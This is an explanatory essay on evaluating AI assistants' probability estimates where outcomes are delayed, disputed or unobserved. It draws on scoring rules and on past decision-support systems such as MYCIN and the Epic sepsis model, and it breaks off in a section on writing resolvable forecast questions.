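# Evaluating AI systems that give probabilities where the truth is hard to check

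## What graded confidence means and why some of it is hard to check

A system gives graded confidence when it attaches a degree of belief to a claim instead of just asserting it. The system's stated confidence may be a number, such as 70%, or a phrase that stands for one, such as "fairly likely". Human forecasters have long worked this way. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) noted in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that probabilistic forecasts had become routine in weather prediction, and by then statisticians had developed methods for judging them. Those methods assume that the outcome becomes known, so that a forecast of rain, for example, can be compared with whether it rained.

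Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a probability to almost any claim, including claims whose truth nobody will learn for years, or ever. A hard-to-test domain is a field full of such claims, where correct answers are late, disputed, rare, hidden by the decision that was made, or impossible to observe.

People already pay for these probabilities. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual product as a leading language model inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process before it answers. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (The Straits Times, 2026). The start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios of regulatory change and has worked for the British government. A co-founder of its competitor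 FutureSearch expects interest from people who choose which medical treatments to fund.

Research funders are experimenting too, though mostly with scores and recommendations rather than probabilities. UKRI, which distributes public research money in Britain, has announced a trial that compares what an AI system would have concluded about past applications with the decisions made at the time. The Estonian Research Council also plans a test. ERR News' *Prorector* (2026) reports that Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised objections after the council wrote to the university about it. One of them, which is fair and difficult to meet, was that the letter did not give the criteria for evaluating the results.

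### A funder and its assistant

In an invented example, a foundation that funds medical research receives 400 proposals a year and can afford 80. An AI assistant reads each proposal and gives the probability that the project will succeed. It gives 70% for one proposal to develop a vaccine. The foundation's programme officer wants to know whether to believe that number, but five separate problems make this hard to judge.

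The simplest reason a forecast can be hard to check is delay. A vaccine project may take a decade to work or fail, and the foundation must decide on the next 400 proposals long before then. Staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy record predictions about their own grants, such as "I'm 70% confident the grantee will achieve milestone #1 within 1 year" (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Only 13% of the predictions looked four years or more ahead. When GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reviewed the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, it had results for 198. Short forecasts come due first, so the early record of any such exercise leans towards them. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, but it limited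 that finding to the forecasts its staff had chosen to make. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and could learn little from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge.

Vagueness creates a different obstacle, because people can dispute what counts as success no matter how long they wait. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils, and they stress that no gold standard exists for the quality of a proposal. Reviewers' scores for the same applications had an average rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among members of the funding panels, the figure was 0.38. Judging projects by their results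 would not settle the dispute, since a vaccine that researchers abandon because of unexpected side effects may still have been a reasonable idea. Ten years later, one reader could still count the foundation's vaccine project a success because it produced sound trial data, while another could count it a failure because no vaccine came of it.

Nobody carries out the 320 proposals that the foundation turns down, so nobody learns whether they would have succeeded. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels: an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial also prevents anyone from observing what the defendant would have done outside. It also cites research on credit, in which tests on approved applicants gave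 a misleading picture of an algorithm's accuracy for all applicants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, known since at least the 1980s as verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, and accuracy figures based on those patients can be wrong for the rest. Sometimes the only substitute for a missing outcome is an informed guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological prognosis, where treatment decisions leave some patients with no observed recovery outcome. For those patients, it relies on experts' opinions of what would have happened. The foundation's problem gets worse once the panel starts to follow the assistant, because the panel then turns down the proposals to which the assistant gives low confidence,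 and nobody can learn whether the assistant was wrong about them.

Breakthroughs, which the foundation presumably cares about most, are also rare. Suppose one funded project in a hundred leads to one. With 80 independent grants a year, the foundation has a 45% chance of seeing no breakthrough in any given year. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 20%. If one assistant puts the chance of a breakthrough at 1% per project and another puts it at 2%, the programme officer might not be able to tell which is nearer the truth, even with several years of complete records.

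Finally, suppose that the foundation funds the vaccine project and everyone agrees that it succeeded. The team might have found other money and reached the same result, and no one can rerun the year without the grant to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with an election. The economy may do badly in the year after a party wins because it was already doing badly and voters reacted to that. A forecast that the economy will do badly if the party wins can then be accurate without showing anything about the effect of voting for it. Similarly, the foundation's grantees may do well simply because its panel picks strong teams. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, is trying to avoid this problem by using the strategy game Freeciv, in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and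 watch what follows.

Choosing a good milestone removes some of these obstacles. For example, the foundation can quickly learn whether a team enrolled its first patient within a year, and the result is hard to dispute and common enough to count. But the foundation still cannot observe this result for the proposals it rejected, and enrolling a first patient is only an early step towards a vaccine.

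### What a probability commits its giver to

A forecaster who gives a claim a 70% probability should think 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. About seven in ten of all the claims she gives 70% should also turn out to be true.

If the vaccine project fails, that does not refute the assistant's 70%, which allowed a 30% chance of failure. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Groups of outcomes provide stronger evidence, which is why GiveWell reviewed its forecasts in aggregate. If ten independent claims each have a true chance of 70%, four or fewer will come true about 5% of the time, so a record of four in ten is grounds for suspicion but little more. With a hundred such claims, the chance that forty or fewer come true is less than one in a million.

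Several misses are weaker evidence against a forecaster if they are not independent. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, but some experts reply that AI capabilities rise and fall together, so the repeated misses may amount to one large miss. The foundation could face the same difficulty. If thirty of its projects depend on a single new way of delivering vaccines, they may all fail for one reason, and those failures would be much weaker evidence than thirty independent ones.

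### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true, so 80% of the claims given 80% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates true claims from false ones, even if it is too high or too low overall. Forecasters often call this resolution, as Open Philanthropy does. Coherence is whether a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. For instance, the chances of success and failure should add up to 100%.

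A system can have any one of these without the others. Suppose thirty of a hundred completed projects succeeded, so the base rate, the share of successes in the group, is 30%. An assistant that gives every project 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless to a panel that has to choose between them. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast climatology, the local historical average. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that its predictions are not very specific. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the extreme case with questions that a model answers correctly half the time. Giving 50% confidence to every answer produced a calibration error of 0.00 but scored 0.50 on a standard measure of ranking, the same as tossing a coin.

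If the assistant instead gives 90% to each of the thirty successes and 80% to each of the seventy failures, its ranking is perfect but its calibration is very poor, since claims given 80% never come true. Thelwall and colleagues found a milder form of this with real proposals. All of their models gave higher scores on average than the human reviewers did, and the models' scores were closer together, yet the best model's rankings still had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a missing ranking. An evaluator with enough known answers can fit a rule that replaces the assistant's 80% with a lower number, which is called recalibration, but no such rule can rank a hundred claims that all received the same probability.

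Probabilities are coherent when they fit together arithmetically, which is a separate matter from whether they are calibrated. An assistant that gives every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is coherent, but it is badly calibrated if most of the projects fail. An assistant can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it gives fifty projects a 40% chance of success and another fifty a 20% chance, and that twenty of the first group and ten of the second succeed. Asked separately for the chance of failure, it gives 70% for every project, and seventy of the hundred do fail. All these figures are calibrated, but the two probabilities for each project add up to 110% or 90%, so at least one of them must be wrong for that project. An evaluator can detect this before any project has begun, so checking coherence is useful where outcomes are missing.

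### Proper scoring rules

To compare two assistants, or two versions of one, an evaluator needs a single score that reflects both calibration and discrimination. The score must also give a forecaster no reason to report anything other than what she believes. A proper scoring rule meets this condition because she can expect no other report to score better than the probability she actually holds. The rule is strictly proper if she can expect every other report to score worse.

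The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, averaged over the questions. Lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery sum over both possible outcomes and reverse the sign, which doubles the size of the figures and changes nothing else.) If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

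q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She cannot change the term q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting the wrong number, and it is zero only when p equals q.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed, it becomes a penalty, so lower is again better. Here is how both scores work out when the true chance is 80%, using natural logarithms.

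| Reported probability | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | infinite |

When the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who reports 95% scores better than one who reports 80% four times out of five, but scores worse on average because the penalty in the fifth case is so large. Some plausible scoring rules don't favor honesty in this way. The linear score, for example, gives the forecaster the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. With the same 80% chance, an honest report then scores 0.68 on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.80. Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

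Rare events are hard to evaluate even with proper scores. If breakthroughs happen in 1% of projects, an assistant that gives each project a 1% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and an assistant that gives each a 0% chance has 0.01. The logarithmic score separates the two, because the penalty for a 0% forecast is infinite once a breakthrough occurs, but the evaluator has to wait for that breakthrough.

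It is also unsafe to compare scores across different sets of questions, because q(1 − q) is small for easy questions and large for hard ones. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, raises this problem about ForecastBench, a public comparison of human and AI forecasters. Its index gives 50 to someone who always answers 50-50 and 100 to an infallible oracle. The best AI systems now score 68.8, just behind the typical elite human forecaster at 68.9. But the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

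### The order of the work

The programme officer first frames the question, because no later step can fix one such as "will the project succeed?" if its readers disagree about what counts as success. She then elicits the assistant's confidence under fixed conditions, so that the number reflects the proposal rather than the wording of the request. Where answers exist or will soon arrive, she scores the assistant against them with a proper scoring rule. For rejected proposals and distant outcomes, she has to cross-check by other means, such as coherence and expert judgement, which give weaker evidence. She next tests whether panels that see the assistant's numbers choose better than panels that do not, since even a well-calibrated assistant may not improve their choices. Only then can she decide which of the foundation's questions to put to the assistant, and how much weight the panel should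 give to a confidence of 70%.

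## How earlier decision-support systems failed, and which failures recur

Long before language models existed, doctors had computer programs that gave graded advice. Some used rules supplied by experts, and others used statistics from earlier patients. Researchers tested several of these programs on thousands of patients. The results are useful for deciding how much weight to give a confidence of 70%, because outsiders could often trace the programs' errors to a cause.

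### MYCIN and its certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Given a patient's findings, the program listed the organisms most likely responsible and recommended drugs. It used about 200 if-then rules in 1975 and about 500 in a later version. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team's own account, reports that the specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 meant that the evidence proved the conclusion, −1 meant that the evidence disproved it, and 0 meant that the evidence had no bearing on it.

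Suppose two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b. MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a),

so the second rule removed a share b of whatever doubt the first had left. Two rules at 0.6 give 0.84, and a third brings the total to 0.936. That is sensible if the rules rest on three separate observations. But the total is the same if all three rest on a single finding, such as one laboratory result that three rules describe in different words. The patient's record then contains one reason for the conclusion, worth 0.6, and the program reports more than 0.9.

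MYCIN's rule format made this kind of double counting easy. The main condition of a rule could not be an "or", so an author who wanted to write "A or B or C suggests D" was supposed to split it into three rules. If A, B and C all held, the program counted each as separate evidence for D, although an expert who weighed the original sentence as a whole might have given a very different number. Weak evidence also added up quickly, with ten rules at 0.1 each giving 0.65 and thirty giving 0.96. The team noticed this and thought of ways to reduce the effect, but never built them because the problem did not become serious in MYCIN's work on infectious diseases.

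MYCIN's handling of contrary evidence caused more visible trouble. Until about 1977, the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the total for a conclusion to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 at which MYCIN began to treat a conclusion as known. This sometimes led to wrong inferences, so the team changed the formula. The new one gave about 0.99 for the same evidence.

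### What the critics found

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan presented their certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. In a 1976 critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams showed that a large part of the model was probability theory with an unstated assumption that the pieces of evidence were statistically independent, both among all patients and among patients with the disease.

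This condition is stricter than it looks. If one patient in eleven has a disease, a finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 makes the disease eight times as likely, raising its probability from 9% to 73%. A second, independent finding can multiply that probability by at most 1.375 before it exceeds 100%, so the second finding's certainty factor must be below 0.04. If an expert gave both findings 0.7, no population of patients could match those numbers. Adams pointed out that Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned the restriction.

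He also showed that certainty factors could put two hypotheses in the wrong order. For a single favourable finding, the factor is

(probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

If a finding raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90%, its certainty factor is 0.5. If it raises another from 20% to 80%, the factor is 0.75. A doctor who ranks the two by certainty factor puts the less probable one first, because the factor measures how far the evidence moved each belief but not where the belief started. The 1980s paper *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (online copy dated 2014) is mainly about this confusion between a change in belief and a level of belief. It found the problem in the medical programs MYCIN and INTERNIST-1.

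The MYCIN team's partial answer was that the certainty factor nearly equals the final probability when a hypothesis starts out very improbable, as any one organism out of many candidates does. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, also a paper from the 1980s, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) disputed a supposed advantage of rules, that each one could stand alone. An author can add or delete a rule without editing the others, which they call syntactic modularity. Semantic modularity also requires a rule to keep its meaning whatever else the doctor knows, and they argue that rules about uncertain matters rarely meet this requirement. For instance, how strongly a fever suggests meningitis depends on whether the doctor has already found another infection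 that explains it.

In 1976, members of the MYCIN team argued about whether rules could be written and weighted independently of one another. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, used small factors such as 0.05 and 0.1 that mattered only when several added up. Bill Clancey objected that nobody can weigh a fact independently of its context. He wrote that some combinations of findings make no sense together, and that a physician who met one would stop to ask why the patient had received a certain drug. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system.

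A certainty factor in MYCIN could also reflect things other than evidence. One rule suggested treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, although other organisms can also infect burns. Because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, the team gave it extra weight so that the program would consider it. This was good medicine, but the number then combined how likely the infection was with how bad it would be to miss it. Some factors also included the rule author's doubt about the rule, so a reader who saw 0.2 could not tell how much each of these had contributed.

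Shortliffe himself later joined the search for a replacement. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommended networks that show explicitly which facts depend on which. If three reports come from one laboratory result, the person building the network can draw all three as consequences of that result, so the calculation counts it only once.

### Why the advice held up anyway

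*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), another critical paper from the 1980s, notes that Shortliffe and Buchanan justified the factors by showing that MYCIN performed as well as experts. This raises the question of why the program's advice was good if its numbers were so poorly founded.

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's results depended on the precision of its rules' certainty factors. They ran ten meningitis cases through the system repeatedly, rounding all the factors more coarsely each time. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of organisms in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. Rounding to thirds changed the list in five cases and the therapy in one. When the factors could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three.

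*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this to how MYCIN used its numbers. Chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program seldom needed the combining formula. Therapy was even more stable because one drug works against many organisms. Adams also credited the short chains and simple hypotheses, and warned that the model would do worse in many other fields. Ten cases is also a small sample. If rounding to 0.2 changed the therapy in a quarter of all patients, a sample of ten would still show no change about 6% of the time.

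This defence applies much better to MYCIN's prescriptions than to its numbers. The team conceded that there would have been reason to doubt the program's choice if it had been required to name a single best diagnosis. The foundation that has 400 proposals and money for 80 is in a similar position, because one grant can't cover several proposals the way one antibiotic covers several bacteria. A small error in the assistant's confidence can therefore change whether a proposal is funded.

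The ten cases were also all within the field the meningitis rules covered, so they could not show what happens outside it. A program of this design can reach only the conclusions its authors wrote rules for. If a patient's fever has a cause that nobody included, the rules about fever still apply and still add to the certainty of some other conclusion. Engineers call this brittleness. Even within its field, MYCIN depended on users and authors agreeing on what words meant. Users had to say, for example, whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the team admitted that it could not rule out misunderstandings.

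### A score for a war that did not happen

Soviet intelligence applied weighted indicators to a question with no past cases. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a special KGB unit that managed a computer program called the VRYAN model. The model was meant to measure the balance of forces objectively and to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to its opponents that it might consider a preemptive attack. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the report's statements that the model drew on "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it.

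Nobody could have fitted those weights to earlier NATO attacks, because there had been none. The KGB would also have learned very little by waiting. Suppose one model put the chance of an attack at 10% a year and another put it at 1%. Three years without an attack would have a probability of 73% under the first model and 97% under the second, which gives little reason to prefer either. If the Soviet Union had acted on a warning and struck first, no one could have found out whether NATO had been about to attack.

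Historians disagree about how dangerous the period was. The National Security Archive (2015) takes the report as proof that the war scare was real, while a CIA review of 1984 played down the danger. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a similar split over whether events in November 1983 came close to war. Whichever side is right, the size of the database was not evidence that the score was correct. A long list of indicators supporting an AI assistant's forecast deserves the same caution if nobody has checked the indicators' weights against outcomes.

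### The abdominal pain program

Statistical programs avoid one weakness of expert rules because their numbers come from counting past cases. A program at the General Infirmary in Leeds diagnosed patients with sudden abdominal pain using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It started from how common each diagnosis was, then adjusted for how often each of the patient's symptoms occurred with that diagnosis. Its data came from the records of 600 earlier patients, according to *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972).

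de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested the program on 304 patients as they arrived, without selecting them. It was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, which comes to 37 fewer correct diagnoses.

The Bayesian program for abdominal pain did much worse elsewhere. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right in only 48% to 59% of them. An amended version reached 56% to 62%, still below the doctors' 65%. Sutton concluded that systems of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

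The doctors were also less accurate than those in Leeds, so the Scottish cases may have been harder, or the standard for a correct diagnosis stricter. But that can explain only part of the change, because the Leeds doctors were 12 points behind the program, while the Scottish doctors were 6 to 17 points ahead of the original version. The mix of diseases and the way doctors recorded symptoms may also have differed between the hospitals. Dependence between symptoms, which Adams found to be a problem in MYCIN, is a less likely cause, because researchers who later allowed for it in diagnosing abdominal pain got no significant gain in accuracy.

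Other hospitals reported success with a different test, which compared periods with and without computer support. I. D. Adams (not the Adams who criticised MYCIN), Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared periods before and after a computer system was installed, across eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. At one English hospital, Scarlett, Cooke and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain at Middlesbrough General Hospital*, compared two years with the system to one year without it and reported that the whole surgical team's diagnoses had become more accurate.

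These findings are compatible with Sutton's, because they concern the doctors' accuracy and his concern the program's. Doctors who have to enter every symptom in a standard form, and who know that someone is counting their mistakes, may improve even if the computer's advice is mediocre. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the form, the monitoring and the advice. Likewise, the foundation could see better decisions after buying an assistant without learning whether the statements it rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time.

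### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. The model drew on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

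Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random scores would give 0.5. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Epic had stated 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* restates their findings that the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had it, less than double the rate among all patients.

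Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), and part of the gap between the two sides' results comes from what each counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

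The timing of predictions also matters. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. This is a form of leakage, in which a system receives information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Leakage can make a model look accurate when it is only detecting that a doctor has already acted on a suspicion. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened, which made their test harder and much closer to what a hospital needs.

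Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that discrimination for five Epic models was lower and more variable in outside tests than in the company's own figures.

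Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It performed better than the first version on the same patients, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The test also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, they were 30% of all sepsis cases.

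Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to doctors. Across 198,494 encounters, the area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. The choice of definition alone made about as much difference as the choice of hospital did in the four-system study. With the definition that gave 0.89, the figure fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a different method to measure performance before clinicians suspected sepsis and found only small drops, so it is unclear how much warning the model adds to what doctors already know.

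The second version's scores are not probabilities either. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. After they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between score and observed frequency was 0.05 at best. That gap was larger than the base rate of sepsis, which was 2.9% of encounters under the definition used.

### When the base rate changes

A probability can be right in one place and wrong in another even if the evidence is equally good in both. Suppose a warning sign appears in 56% of patients with a disease and 6% of patients without it. The first hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 20% have the disease. The sign appears in 1,120 of the 2,000 sick patients and 480 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so 70% of the patients who show it are sick. At a second hospital of the same size, only 2% have the disease. The sign appears in 112 of the 200 sick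 patients and 588 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only 16% of the patients who show it are sick.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and a base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the sign multiplies the odds by 9.33. At the second hospital, the odds start at 2 to 98. Multiplying them by 9.33 gives odds of 0.19, or a probability of 16%.

If the foundation tested its assistant on ordinary projects, of which 20% succeed, and then used it on very ambitious ones, of which 2% do, a forecast of 70% would in the same way mean a 16% chance of success. The programme officer can make this correction if she knows both base rates and if the evidence separates successes from failures equally well in both groups. The sepsis results give reason to doubt that it does, since the model separated patients much better at some hospitals than at others. The cutoff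 score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. The base rate for very ambitious projects is also hard to know, because the foundation may have only a handful of completed ones from which to estimate it.

### Drift, and predictions that change the outcome

Conditions at a single hospital can also change after a model has passed its tests, which is called drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. By then the hospitals had 43% more alerts, even though they had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after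 nurses complained that there were too many.

The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts do not show that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers add that even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. A sudden jump in a system's output is still a reason to recheck its accuracy, and an evaluator can see the jump long before outcomes are known. Finding no drift over a short period does not show that a system will remain stable. Dutta and colleagues found none in the second version, but they looked at less than six months.

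When people act on a prediction, they can also change the outcome used to test it, which can make a system look better than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient may count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy in their study, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small: the sepsis rate at the four health systems did not rise after the model changed, and the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the first version.

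Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk each, and doctors respond with treatment that halves it. About 20 patients fall ill instead of 40, so the model looks overconfident because doctors acted on its predictions. Hospitals can avoid both distortions by first recording a model's predictions without showing them to doctors, as Mass General Brigham did. The foundation could do the same for one year by recording the assistant's confidence and keeping it from the panel. Otherwise, a project rated 90% likely to succeed may attract extra money and attention and succeed because of them.

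### What to look for in a language-model assistant

Language models are not built with certainty factors, so they cannot inherit MYCIN's formula. They might still double-count evidence for other reasons, for example by treating five news stories about one pilot study as five separate findings. The history of medical decision-support systems gives reason to suspect this, but experiments are needed to test it. Other failures come from the situation and can affect any system. No system gets feedback about an event that never happens, and any forecast can change the outcome if people act on it.

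| Failure | Mechanism | Does it recur in language-model assistants? | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-counted evidence | Several items repeat one finding and the system adds them up | Analogy only, from MYCIN | Restate one finding in several documents; confidence should barely move |
| Change in belief taken for level of belief | The number shows how far evidence moved a belief and ignores where it started | Analogy only, from MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 | Keep the evidence the same and change the stated base rate; confidence should change |
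| Evidence weighed without its context | A finding gets the same weight whatever else is true | Analogy only, from MYCIN | Add a fact that explains the finding away; confidence should fall |
| Likelihood mixed with importance | Serious outcomes get extra weight | Analogy only, from MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule | Change only the consequences of an error; confidence should stay the same |
| Brittleness | The case lies outside what the system covers, but it still gives a number | Analogy only; for MYCIN this follows from the design | Include cases from outside the field and cases with vital facts missing |
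| Score without outcomes | Nobody can check the weights because the event has not happened | Yes, by the nature of the question; VRYAN is the example | Ask which past outcomes support the number; if there are none, treat it as opinion |
| Score taken for a probability | The number belongs to a scale of its own | Partial evidence: Thelwall and colleagues found scores higher than reviewers', but these rated quality, not probability | Compare stated confidence with how often claims turn out true |
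| Loss of accuracy at a new site | Cases, records or definitions differ from those in the first test | Analogy only, from the abdominal pain program and the Epic model | Test on local cases, and score against more than one definition |
| Base-rate shift | The event is rarer or more common than in the cases used for testing | Analogy only; the arithmetic applies to any system whose confidence does not adjust | Score groups with different base rates separately |
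| Leakage | An input reveals that someone already knows or suspects the answer | Analogy only, from the Epic model | Remove everything dated after the first human suspicion and score again |
| Drift | Cases change after testing, or the supplier changes the model | Analogy only, from sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Repeat a fixed set of questions regularly and track the average confidence on new cases |
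| Outcome altered by the prediction | People act on the number, and the action changes the result or its label | Expected wherever people act on the number; direct evidence comes only from medicine | Record confidence silently for a period, or hide it for a random share of cases |

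## Writing the questions and eliciting the confidence

Most of these tests need a definite claim with a confidence attached, and grant reviewers rarely write definite claims. A reviewer of the vaccine proposal might write that "this line of research is promising". No later event could clearly prove her wrong, so if the assistant agrees with 70% confidence, nobody can score the 70%.

### From a judgement to a claim

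A question resolves when its answer becomes known under criteria that someone fixed beforehand. To write one that will resolve, the programme officer needs a date, a threshold and a named judge. She could replace the reviewer's sentence with four claims, each of which begins "if the foundation funds this project":

- By 31 December 2028, a public trial registry will show that the team has vaccinated at least 30 volunteers.
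- By 31 December 2029, the team will have published results in which at least 70% of volunteers reach the antibody level named in the proposal.
- By 31 December 2031, another funder or a company will have committed at least $5 million to the same vaccine.
- On 1 March 2032, at least two of three named vaccine researchers, who have not seen the forecast, will say that they would fund the project again.

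The foundation's statistician, who does not sit on the panel, rules on the first three. If the panel turns the proposal down, she records all four as void, not false. It also helps to test the wording on finished projects. Two colleagues can each use the files of twenty such projects to mark the claims true or false independently. If they disagree about five of the twenty, the wording needs more work, because even a perfect forecaster would lose points on it.

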